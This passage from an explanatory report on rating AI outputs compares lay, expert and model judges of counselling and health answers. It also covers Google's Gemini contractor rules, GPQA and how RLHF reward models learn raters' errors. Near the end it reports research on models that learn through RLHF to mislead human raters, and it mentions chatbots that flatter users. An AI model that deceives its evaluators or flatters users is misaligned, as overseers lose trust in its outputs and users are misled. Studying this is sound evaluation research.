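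Visible evidence helped the crowd only to a limited extent. When a supporter asked "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", everyone could see it was a question, but the crowd worker gave it the top mark for exploring the person's feelings, while the experts rated it as weak. The experts thought it was superficial and pushed the work of support back onto the person or their friends.

### Whether a counselling reply makes sense

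Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Experts Needed?*, came to a more favourable conclusion about lay raters. This is the study in which lay and expert ratings matched less well on GPT-3's replies than on GPT-2's, as Reiter, one of its authors, reported. It was about "reflections", short replies in which a counsellor tells clients what they seem to be saying. Reflections are a central technique in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as smoking.

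The researchers took 15 excerpts from counselling sessions, each with the therapist's actual reflection, and had the two models write alternatives. Nine lay people and nine specialists in motivational interviewing assessed the replies without knowing their source. Three people from each group judged whether each reply was coherent and consistent with the conversation. If it wasn't, they chose a reason, such as "off-topic" or "parroting" (repeating the client unnaturally).

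| Replies | Lay people who found them coherent | Experts who found them coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 107 by GPT-2 | 41% | 38% |
| 133 by GPT-3 | 65% | 82% |
| 15 by therapists, mixed with GPT-2's | 84% | 82% |
| The same 15, mixed with GPT-3's | 60% | 73% |

Lay people and experts rated GPT-2 similarly, but lay people were much harder on GPT-3. Most of the difference came from parroting, which lay people chose for 19% of GPT-3's replies and experts for 7%. A reflection is supposed to repeat the client's meaning, and someone who doesn't know this may mistake good practice for clumsy copying. Lay raters were too harsh here, but the crowd in Kumar and colleagues' study was too generous, so a developer can't correct for inexperience by taking a fixed amount off every lay score.

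Lay people also rated the therapists' replies significantly lower when they saw them alongside GPT-3's smoother ones. The experts' ratings fell less, and the drop was not significant. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only 15 therapist replies, but the results suggest that the other texts in a batch can change a lay rater's standard.

The fall in correlation between the two groups probably overstates how much worse lay people did on GPT-3. Experts found most of its replies coherent, which left less variation for lay people to match. Agreement among the experts also fell, from 0.44 to 0.04 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure corrected for chance. However, pairs of experts gave the same verdict a little over 70% of the time in both rounds.

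The two studies asked different questions, which could explain much of the difference in their findings. Anyone who reads a conversation can check whether a reply fits it. It is harder to tell whether the reply would comfort someone, and judging whether it is good counselling takes training. Kumar and colleagues' data support this explanation. In Empathetic Dialogues, the crowd's agreement with the experts was 0.56 on whether replies were appropriate and on-topic, which is within the range of the experts' agreement with one another (0.44 to 0.58). The crowd's agreement with the experts fell to 0.15 on whether the same replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings. Gemini agreed with the experts less than the crowd did on the first question (0.23) and more on the second (0.35).

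The raters differed too. Wu and colleagues recruited acquaintances so that they could monitor them closely, paid them $19.50 an hour, and gave them a tutorial with examples that they could reopen at any time. The raters lacked knowledge of counselling but had far more guidance and supervision than most crowd workers get. They also answered only yes or no, while most of Kumar and colleagues' questions used five- or seven-point scales. The results show that committed lay people can judge coherence, but crowd workers might do worse. Wu and colleagues also did not test whether the replies were good counselling, and a coherent reply can be poor counselling.

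### Health advice that sounds right

A lay reader can find health advice clear and relevant without noticing that it is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared lay and medical judgments of the same answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, marked the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers counted 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

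The lay experiments used 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the first experiment, 98 participants guessed whether each answer came from a doctor or a machine. They were right about half the time, and were as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 other participants each rated ten answers without knowing the source.

| Lay rating | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
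|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers somewhat above the low-accuracy ones, but their ratings would have been nearly useless as a filter. If lay readers had screened all 150 GPT-3 answers and approved them at these rates, they would have passed about 80 of the 84 high-accuracy answers and 57 of the 66 low-accuracy ones. Low-accuracy answers would have made up 42% of those that passed, compared with 44% of the original 150.

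For example, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor on the site said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. GPT-3's answer is easy to read and suitably cautious, and nothing in it would alert a lay reader to the problem.

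Three of the original four physicians also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from AI, and scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference on any of the three. Some answers may therefore have been placed in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew that AI had written them. The standard for accuracy was also fairly strict, since an answer with three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" went into that group. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to rely on lay people to check facts, and it shows that experts also need to rate answers without knowing the source.

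GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards, and its answers averaged only about 40 words. Current models make fewer medical errors. Their remaining errors are probably no easier for lay people to see, but this study doesn't measure how often today's readers would miss them.

### Model judges and specialists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested whether a model judge could substitute for a clinician in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 questions for each field and collected answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field. GPT-4, acting as the model judge, compared the same answers, and ten lay people per field, recruited through Prolific, later did so too.

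| Who agreed | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the judge, prompted to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with the judge, prompted to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The AI judge agreed with lay people more than with specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences, so a judge may favor the answers lay people like and overlook the same problems. The study did not test this explanation directly.

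The sample of questions was also small. Every figure for the judge is a multiple of 4%, or one question in 25, so the improvement from telling the judge to act as an expert may be a single question in each field. Szymanski and colleagues report that the difference between lay people and experts was highly significant, but if they counted agreement over 25 questions, the difference was four questions in dietetics and five in mental health.

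The raters' reasons are more informative. Psychologists objected when an answer told the user what they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms, and a dietitian objected when one didn't stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. The judge often missed such problems, and its explanations tended to repeat what was in the question or the answer. It also treated detail as a sign of clarity, whereas specialists usually preferred a short, well-ordered answer. One psychologist noted that too much information could cause needless worry in a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

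GPT-4 is now several generations old, and results from newer tests vary heavily by task. Model judges do best when the question is narrow and the text they are judging contains the evidence. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three models decided whether an AI doctor had given in to pressure from a simulated emergency patient. Two physicians rated 95 of the same conversations. Kappa was 0.94 between the physicians, and 0.96 and 0.94 between the panel's majority and each physician. Even with agreement this high, judges can miss a whole category. The panel never used the "avoidance" label, which one physician gave to about 5% of conversations and the other to about 11%.

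A careful rubric, which lists specific criteria for marking an answer, has also produced good agreement on suicide risk, a harder subject. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which clinicians rated the safety of simulated conversations. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.77, and 0.76 when GPT-4o was added as a rater. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the same rubric, the developers attribute the agreement partly to narrowing the questions and arranging them in a flow.

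Broader comparisons have found weaker agreement between models and experts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared pairs of answers to questions that had come up during patient care, and leading models judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best, but not on how the others ranked, and their judgments produced more lopsided wins. When several models were combined into a jury, the average correlation with the specialists was −0.067, or practically zero.

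A model that judges answers well on one medical task may fail on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini with physicians on five tasks. On one set of teaching cases, Claude agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, agreement for Claude and GPT-5 was only 28% to 30%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

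*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) shows the same pattern across earlier studies. Agreement between judges and clinicians ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting data from records, and from 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports. *AI Consilium* (2026) concludes that developers should test a judge against physicians separately on each criterion. A judge that can identify complete answers may still miss unsafe ones.

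### Clinicians who disagree

Testing a judge against clinicians assumes that clinicians agree on what a good answer is, and in mental health they may not. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight qualities, using shared instructions and a rubric after calibrating their scoring. Their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers typically treat as the minimum. The disagreement was systematic, and in interviews each psychiatrist explained it with a consistent clinical philosophy. Averaging their scores would produce a result that reflects none of their views.

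This contrasts sharply with the clinicians' 0.77 on suicide risk, although the two studies may have calculated reliability differently. Clinicians may agree about what counts as dangerous when somebody mentions suicide, but differ about what makes an ordinary supportive reply good. The narrower questions in the suicide rubric could also explain the difference. Either explanation would be a reason to have clinicians set minimum safety standards before asking them to rank acceptable answers.

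Averaging ratings from more experts can help if their differences are random. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, a single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five measures. By the usual formula for averages, the mean rating of eight such experts would have a reliability of 0.67 to 0.74. On the fifth measure, a single expert's reliability was 0.03, and eight experts would reach only about 0.20. This was partly because the simulated clients seldom resisted, which gave counsellors few chances to show how they would handle resistance.

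Judging by their explanations, some model judges in the same study often gave credit for a respectful tone, coherent structure and quick planning, even when a session had little emotional depth. The experts complained that the AI counsellor was too directive and reflected emotions only superficially. Claude Opus 4.8's criticisms were the closest to theirs. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which used 1,000 conversations with expert ratings, the model judges' scores broadly followed the experts' but were inflated.

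### What each group looks for

Lay people, experts and models may be more useful together if they are good at different things. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay people and five models to write criteria for a good answer. The lay people had previously consulted a dietitian or had help with their studies. Each person worked on three scenarios in one field, while the models covered both fields. People and models wrote criteria after reading the user's request, then revised or added to them after seeing three AI answers.

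In a scenario about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted recommendations with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model's criterion was a detailed assessment of the added sugars, with no limit on the amount. Only the dietitian's criterion would let a rater with no training in nutrition decide whether a particular cereal was a good recommendation.

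The table shows the average number of criteria of four kinds that each participant or model wrote in the nutrition scenarios, before and after seeing the answers.

| Kind of criterion | Dietitians | Lay people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | None | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | None |
| Easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
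| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Lay people thought about layout from the start and never wrote a criterion about the safety of a diet. Dietitians began with nutrition and the questions they would need to ask the client. After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote more criteria about plain language than the lay people did.

Seeing the answers affected people and models differently. When an answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion ruling both out. The models mostly turned features of the answers into requirements, so an answer's mistakes could become part of the standard. The models' criteria also sometimes contradicted the experts'. One model's criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted answers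 to avoid the term. In maths, a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the later steps.

Szymanski and colleagues propose that experts set criteria before anyone has seen an answer, when those criteria depend least on what a model wrote. Lay users would then add what they need to use the answers, and models would help with scale. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of health answers, similarly relies on criteria that physicians wrote. The proposal is sensible, but the researchers did not test whether combined criteria lead to better ratings. The groups were small, and the models were from 2024 and had only minimal prompts. A current model given clinical guidelines would probably write more specific criteria.

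### Lay raters as users

Most people who ask a chatbot for comfort or health advice are lay people, so lay raters are arguably the right judges of whether an answer is clear and makes someone feel understood. By this argument, an expert who disagrees with them on these points is wrong.

The argument is a good one for clarity. In Shekar and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated their own understanding at 3.97 out of 5 for the doctors' answers and about 4.5 for GPT-3's. Some of the doctors' answers were terse and full of typing errors, and another physician might have followed them easily. But participants reported understanding the low-accuracy answers almost as well as the high-accuracy ones, so a clarity score doesn't show whether the advice is safe. Readers can also think they have understood an answer when they haven't, and a developer could test this by asking them what the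 answer told them to do.

The choice of lay rater also matters. A healthy crowd worker may not realise that a long list of symptoms could alarm an anxious reader. Someone who has lived with the condition, or a psychologist who treats it, might recognise this.

The person who receives a reply is the final judge of whether it makes them feel understood. In Perceived Empathy, the people who had told their stories also rated the replies, and on six of the nine questions the crowd agreed with them more than the experts did. Median kappa was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. These results count against treating expert ratings of empathy as the truth.

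Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the recipients may simply both have been generous, perhaps out of politeness. The experts' strictness could also explain some of their low figure, because weighted kappa, like alpha, falls when some raters score consistently lower than others. A correlation would be a fairer test. Lay people seem able to recognise better replies. In the later paper *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues found that participants reliably saw more empathy in replies that met the accepted criteria for it.

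A reply can also make someone feel understood and still do harm. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, a co-author of both studies, gives the example of a chatbot that avoids hard truths by telling users they did everything right. He thinks models still have to learn from human experts when to confront someone. A user might give that kind of reassurance the highest score, and training a chatbot on those scores alone would teach it to flatter. Users' scores for comfort are still worth collecting, but clinicians need to be able to reject an unsafe reply whatever its score.

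## Google's Gemini raters and questions outside their knowledge

In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, lay participants judged health answers. Google has had contractors do similar work on its own chatbot, launched as Bard in 2023 and renamed Gemini in 2024. These raters could get questions on almost any subject, including subjects they knew nothing about. Information about the work comes from leaked documents, the workers and Google's statements. These sources don't measure how often the raters were right, but the documents show what Google asked them to do.

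### Checking answers against the clock

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six current contract workers and copies of workers' instructions. Thousands of people worked on Bard through outsourcing firms such as Appen and Accenture, some paid as little as $14 an hour. The workers said they had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without special expertise. The documents partly support this account, as one example in the instructions concerns evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The documents also show deadlines as short as three minutes.

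At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, which leaves 30 seconds of a three-minute limit to check them. Some raters had less time. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, people who used to judge search results were now choosing the better of two chatbot answers, with limits from 60 seconds to several minutes. Some told the news site Insider that they guessed on technical subjects because they had no time for research.

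Google's guidelines also asked raters to do little research. Raters had to make sure that an answer contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but only from their "current knowledge or quick web search". When judging helpfulness, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". A good score therefore meant that a rater had noticed nothing wrong in a quick look, which is some evidence that an answer about a famous singer is accurate but very little evidence that an answer about a drug dose is.

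In another task, described in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, raters received a question, the chatbot's answer, and a few sentences of evidence with their sources. Google warned them that answers might often misrepresent the evidence or add to it. Lay people are much better suited to this task. If the source gives a starting dose of 10 mg and the answer gives 40 mg, a rater can spot the error without knowing any pharmacology. Elicit's model judge can similarly compare an answer with a gold standard. But the rater still can't tell whether the source applies to the patient, who might have kidney disease and need a lower dose.

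Google told Bloomberg that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. This is possible, but it suggests those raters did not understand the task. They also had little chance to ask, since workers said they had never heard directly from Google about the AI work and could reach the company only through a comment box on each task.

Workers and Google also disagree about time pressure. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the pace of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He later said an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google denied this and said Appen was responsible for reviewing its workers' performance.

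### The rule on skipping

By 2024, raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic were assessing Gemini's answers for truthfulness and other qualities. Google had instructed them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch, citing internal guidance it had seen, reported that this rule had changed.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new instruction to raters: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, raters could still skip a task only if essential information was missing, such as the whole response, or if the task contained harmful content that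 required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified. A Google spokesperson replied that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would score only the parts they understood, which might be the formatting. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark Google had released that week. It tests whether an answer is accurate according to material supplied with the question, so it can't replace a cardiologist's review when the user supplies no source.

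### One cardiology question under both rules

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take 40 mg of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, with amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The US label for simvastatin limits the dose to 20 mg a day for people on amiodarone, because higher doses raise the risk of muscle damage. Answer A is friendly and well laid out, and says the combination is fine with regular check-ups. Answer B gives the correct limit in two blunt sentences. Ten raters, including one former pharmacist, receive both answers.

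Under the old rule, nine raters skip the question and the pharmacist chooses B, so Google gets the right verdict, but from a single rating. If none of the ten knows the subject, Google gets no rating unless it sends the question to someone who does.

Under the new rule, all ten rate the pair. If seven of the nine lay raters prefer A, the friendlier answer, it wins by seven votes to three. This wrong result now looks more solid because it rests on ten ratings.

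The notes could prevent this. If raters score accuracy and style separately, Google can discard the accuracy scores of the nine who said they didn't know the field and keep their style scores. It would then have the pharmacist's verdict plus nine opinions on style, which is better than what the old rule provided. But if raters give only one overall preference, Google can't separate the two. Raters also have to realise that they don't know enough to judge, and answer A gives them no reason to suspect a problem. The old rule had the same weakness, since it also relied on raters to assess their own expertise.

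The rules also affect Gemini's overall score. Suppose Google collects ratings of 1,000 answers. The 900 on everyday subjects are 95% correct, and raters judge all of them correctly. The 100 on specialist subjects are 70% correct. Lay raters approve 95% of the correct specialist answers and 87% of the wrong ones, the same rates at which Shekar and colleagues' participants approved GPT-3's more and less accurate health answers. The last column shows the result if a new version of Gemini gets 90% of the specialist questions right.

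| Who rates the specialist answers | Answers with an accuracy score | Apparent accuracy | Apparent accuracy of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, without mistakes | 1,000 | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Nobody, because lay raters skip them | 900 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Lay raters, and Google ignores their notes | 1,000 | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Lay raters, and Google discards accuracy scores with notes | 900 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

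Only the experts' ratings show that the new version is much better on specialist questions. If raters skip those questions, Google can at least see that 100 answers are unrated and that it needs experts. If they score the answers and Google ignores their notes, it gets a complete set of scores with no sign that a tenth of them are nearly worthless. Google's statement to Engadget did not explain what it did with the notes.

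### Generalists and super raters

Some of GlobalLogic's raters were highly educated. The company had long managed "generalist raters" for Google's search engine, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, and in 2023 it added "super raters" for AI products. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that the first 25 super raters started that May and that most super raters had master's or doctoral degrees. GlobalLogic hired so fast that it turned to staffing agencies. By January 2025, it had about 1,800 raters in the two groups.

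Raters in the higher grade did not necessarily get questions better suited to them. Fraizer writes that super raters did the same kind of work as generalists for more money. A worker with a PhD, whose employer is not named, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity something similar. The firm had recruited people for their knowledge of specific areas of biology, but by the time of the interview workers without advanced degrees were doing the same tasks. A historian with a doctorate is still a lay rater on the simvastatin question. Matching questions to raters' fields would make better use of people the firm already employs, though each question might wait longer for a rating.

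Accounts of pay vary, partly because several firms employed people for the same job. Futurism, citing The Guardian, reports pay of $16 to $21 an hour for GlobalLogic's raters in the United States. A survey by the raters, in Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, found an average of $17.47 for generalists and $21.85 for super raters. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) cites WIRED's report that super raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through subcontractors earned $18 to $22.

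Time limits remained a common complaint. One contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. A rater quoted by Futurism said she felt pressure to work faster while editing material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. These are individual accounts, and the two organizations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances.

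Their survey does show a problem that the new skip rule would not solve. More than 60% of respondents with a time target said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. They presumably skip long and complicated answers most, so a developer may lose ratings on difficult subjects even after telling raters not to skip tasks for lack of expertise.

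In August 2025, GlobalLogic and its subcontractors laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, according to Goreja's account of WIRED's report. One worker said the only reason he was given was a "ramp-down" of the project. Many workers blamed the layoffs on their complaints about pay and conditions. Others feared they had been training their own replacement, and WIRED saw internal documents suggesting GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could do the raters' work. Those documents support the claim that Google wanted an automatic rater, but they don't establish that this plan caused the layoffs.

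Google said that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms were responsible for their working conditions. It has made the same argument about other contractors, with less success. On 8 April 2026, the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of a group of writers and design analysts at Accenture and had to bargain with their union, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* that Google would contest the decision. The ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters.

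Despite automation, Google still used thousands of raters to test its search and AI results in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026).

### What Google does with the ratings

Google has given much the same defence each time. In 2023 it said ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were far from its only way of promoting accuracy. In 2024 it told Engadget that raters also judge style and format, and that their combined ratings help it measure how well its systems work. In 2025 it repeated that ratings don't directly affect its models.

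If this is right, no single bad rating will put a wrong dose into one of Gemini's answers. But if Google uses the combined scores to choose between versions of Gemini, errors the raters share would affect which version users get. Google said in 2023 that it used a sliding scale for "more precise feedback to improve these models".

The defence also covers only ratings, but some contractors did other work. Alba reported that Accenture's workers wrote sample answers for Bard, and Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, told Fraizer that he often rewrote the AI's responses. Developers usually collect such texts to train models, so a writer's mistake could reach the model more directly than a mistaken score.

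If Google trained an automatic rater on scores from people who could not judge the cardiology answers, the rater would probably learn to reward friendly, well-organised text, and could then do so across millions of answers. Google might avoid this by leaving out accuracy scores with notes attached, or by training it on experts' ratings in specialist fields. The reports on WIRED's documents don't say which ratings Google used.

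### Why the instructions are hard to write

Google's difficulty is a larger version of the one Elicit had with its contractors. A guideline covering when a wrong dose matters, for every common drug, would be far too long to consult in three minutes. With a short guideline such as "Rate the parts of the prompt you understand", a rater who understands everything except the medicine has to decide whether to leave the accuracy score blank, choose the middle of the scale, or guess.

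A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had almost no training and had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers they saw. A fact-checker in Florida said the instructions changed three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Raters who have just learned one set of rules will probably make mistakes when the rules change.

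Meeting a target of 97% also depends on who decides what is accurate. If supervisors without medical knowledge wrote the reference answers, the former pharmacist could lose points for choosing B. A business specialist at Outlier, another firm in the survey, said that a reviewer without the relevant expertise had marked down their work.

Developers often try to fill the gaps in short instructions with examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found that workers may copy these examples too closely. They studied 14 collections of test items crowd workers had written for language models, and looked for the most common word pattern in each set of instructions. On average, about 73% of the examples followed that pattern, and so did about 60% of the items workers wrote. In a collection about how long events last, all of the examples used the words "how long",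 and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration.

Parmar and colleagues also compared what workers wrote with and without examples for two of the collections. The usual pattern was much less common without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused it. More examples did not reliably prevent it. In five collections, the pattern was even more common in the workers' items than in the instructions, and these collections tended to have more examples than the others. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker a different random selection of examples from a large and varied pool.

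Those workers were writing questions, so the study doesn't prove that examples influence ratings in the same way, but it suggests a risk in Google's guidelines. One of their examples is an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dates his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google told raters that this error was minor in context. That is reasonable for a question about who somebody is, but a rater might conclude that a wrong number seldom matters. Adding an example in which a small change in a drug dose makes an answer dangerous would make that conclusion less likely. The old skip rule may have had a similar problem, because its only examples were coding and maths. A rater who took these literally would have skipped a programming question and rated the one about simvastatin.

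New instructions can also make scores from different months hard to compare, as changes to Elicit's model judge did. Suppose raters give everyday answers an average of 4.4 out of 5 and, once they can no longer skip specialist answers, cautiously give those a 3. If one question in ten is specialist, Gemini's average would fall from 4.40 to 4.26 even though Gemini hadn't changed. Changes in the workforce can also make scores harder to compare, and GlobalLogic went from about 1,800 raters in January 2025 to about 1,400 by May.

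A developer can measure the effect of new instructions by having people rate old answers again, but some ratings would change even if the instructions stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 pairwise comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of them. The figure was 59% when their first preference had been slight. These people were choosing the answers they would like to receive, so raters following firm rules might be more consistent.

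To separate the two effects, the developer can randomly assign half the raters to the old instructions and half to the new ones, and have both groups score the same answers. Ordinary changes of mind should affect both groups about equally, so any difference in average scores beyond chance comes from the instructions.

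## Hard questions where raters know less than the model

Google's raters had a few minutes for each answer and were told to make only a quick web search. Even more time and unlimited searching can achieve little, as David Rein and colleagues showed in 2023 when they built GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

### Half an hour and a search engine

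Specialists in each science wrote the questions. Another expert in the same field tried each question and commented on it. The writer could then revise it once before a further expert tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also attempted each question, with unrestricted web access.

One of GPQA's creators wrote in a post on an NYU website that pay averaged almost $100 an hour and the whole set cost about $120,000. The budget works out at roughly 15 minutes for each expert attempt and 20 for each non-expert one, but the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses.

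The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of current results from a company that tests models. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If the non-experts either worked out the answer or guessed at random, the share they worked out, k, satisfies

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.34

which gives k = 0.12. By the same calculation, the experts worked out 53%.

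One question asks which of four energy gaps would let a physicist distinguish two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The shorter a state lasts, the less sharply defined its energy is, and the first state's energy is uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. A biologist could find the formula online in a minute, but only after realising that the question is about the uncertainty principle.

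The writers aimed for questions that a search engine could not answer, so the 34% figure doesn't show how non-experts would do on ordinary science questions. The non-experts were also answering questions, not rating answers. A rater who sees a worked solution might catch a mistake in it, or might find it convincing when it is wrong.

The experts' 65% is low partly because some questions were faulty. When experts disagreed with the question's writer, they recognised a mistake of their own in 25% of cases. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35). The remaining 26% may be due to bad questions or further mistakes by the experts. One specialist's answer is therefore an unreliable standard for judging answers to questions this hard.

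### Models that outscore the experts

These human scores are no longer a useful target for AI. Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-3.5 scored 31% on it and the first version of GPT-4o scored 50%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. GPT-6 Astra has reached 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' tests. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes it as "clearly saturated".

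Artificial Analysis presents 65% and 34% as human scores on the Diamond questions, but the NYU post gives 65% as the experts' score on all the questions the team collected. Experts presumably did better on Diamond and non-experts worse, because the team chose questions on which experts agreed and, according to Vals AI, at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

The old scores still matter for rating. Suppose a model answers 96% of such questions correctly, and a rater who is right 34% of the time marks it wrong whenever their answers differ. If their mistakes are independent, the rater will reject a correct answer on 63% of questions (0.96 × 0.66) and correct a wrong one on 1.4% (0.04 × 0.34). The rater would therefore reject about 47 correct answers for every wrong one they corrected. An expert who is right 65% of the time would still reject about 13. At this level, even experts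 have to check the model's reasoning, because comparing its answer with their own would mostly reveal their own mistakes.

### From measuring a model to training it

Bad ratings give a developer a misleading score when they are used only to measure a model, but training on them changes the model itself. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate or compare a sample of the model's answers. Because paying people to judge every answer written during training would cost too much, the developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

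With pairwise comparisons, the reward model gives each answer a score, r. A common formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

On the simvastatin question, for example, seven of nine lay raters preferred the friendly answer with the dangerous dose. The reward model fits their choices best if it scores that answer ln(7/2), or about 1.25, above the correct one. This difference doesn't reflect their reasons for choosing it. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever the preferred answers have in common, so the language model learns the raters' shared error along with their good judgment.

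### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how RLHF affects raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had people judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF, on two tasks where the researchers could establish the truth separately.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

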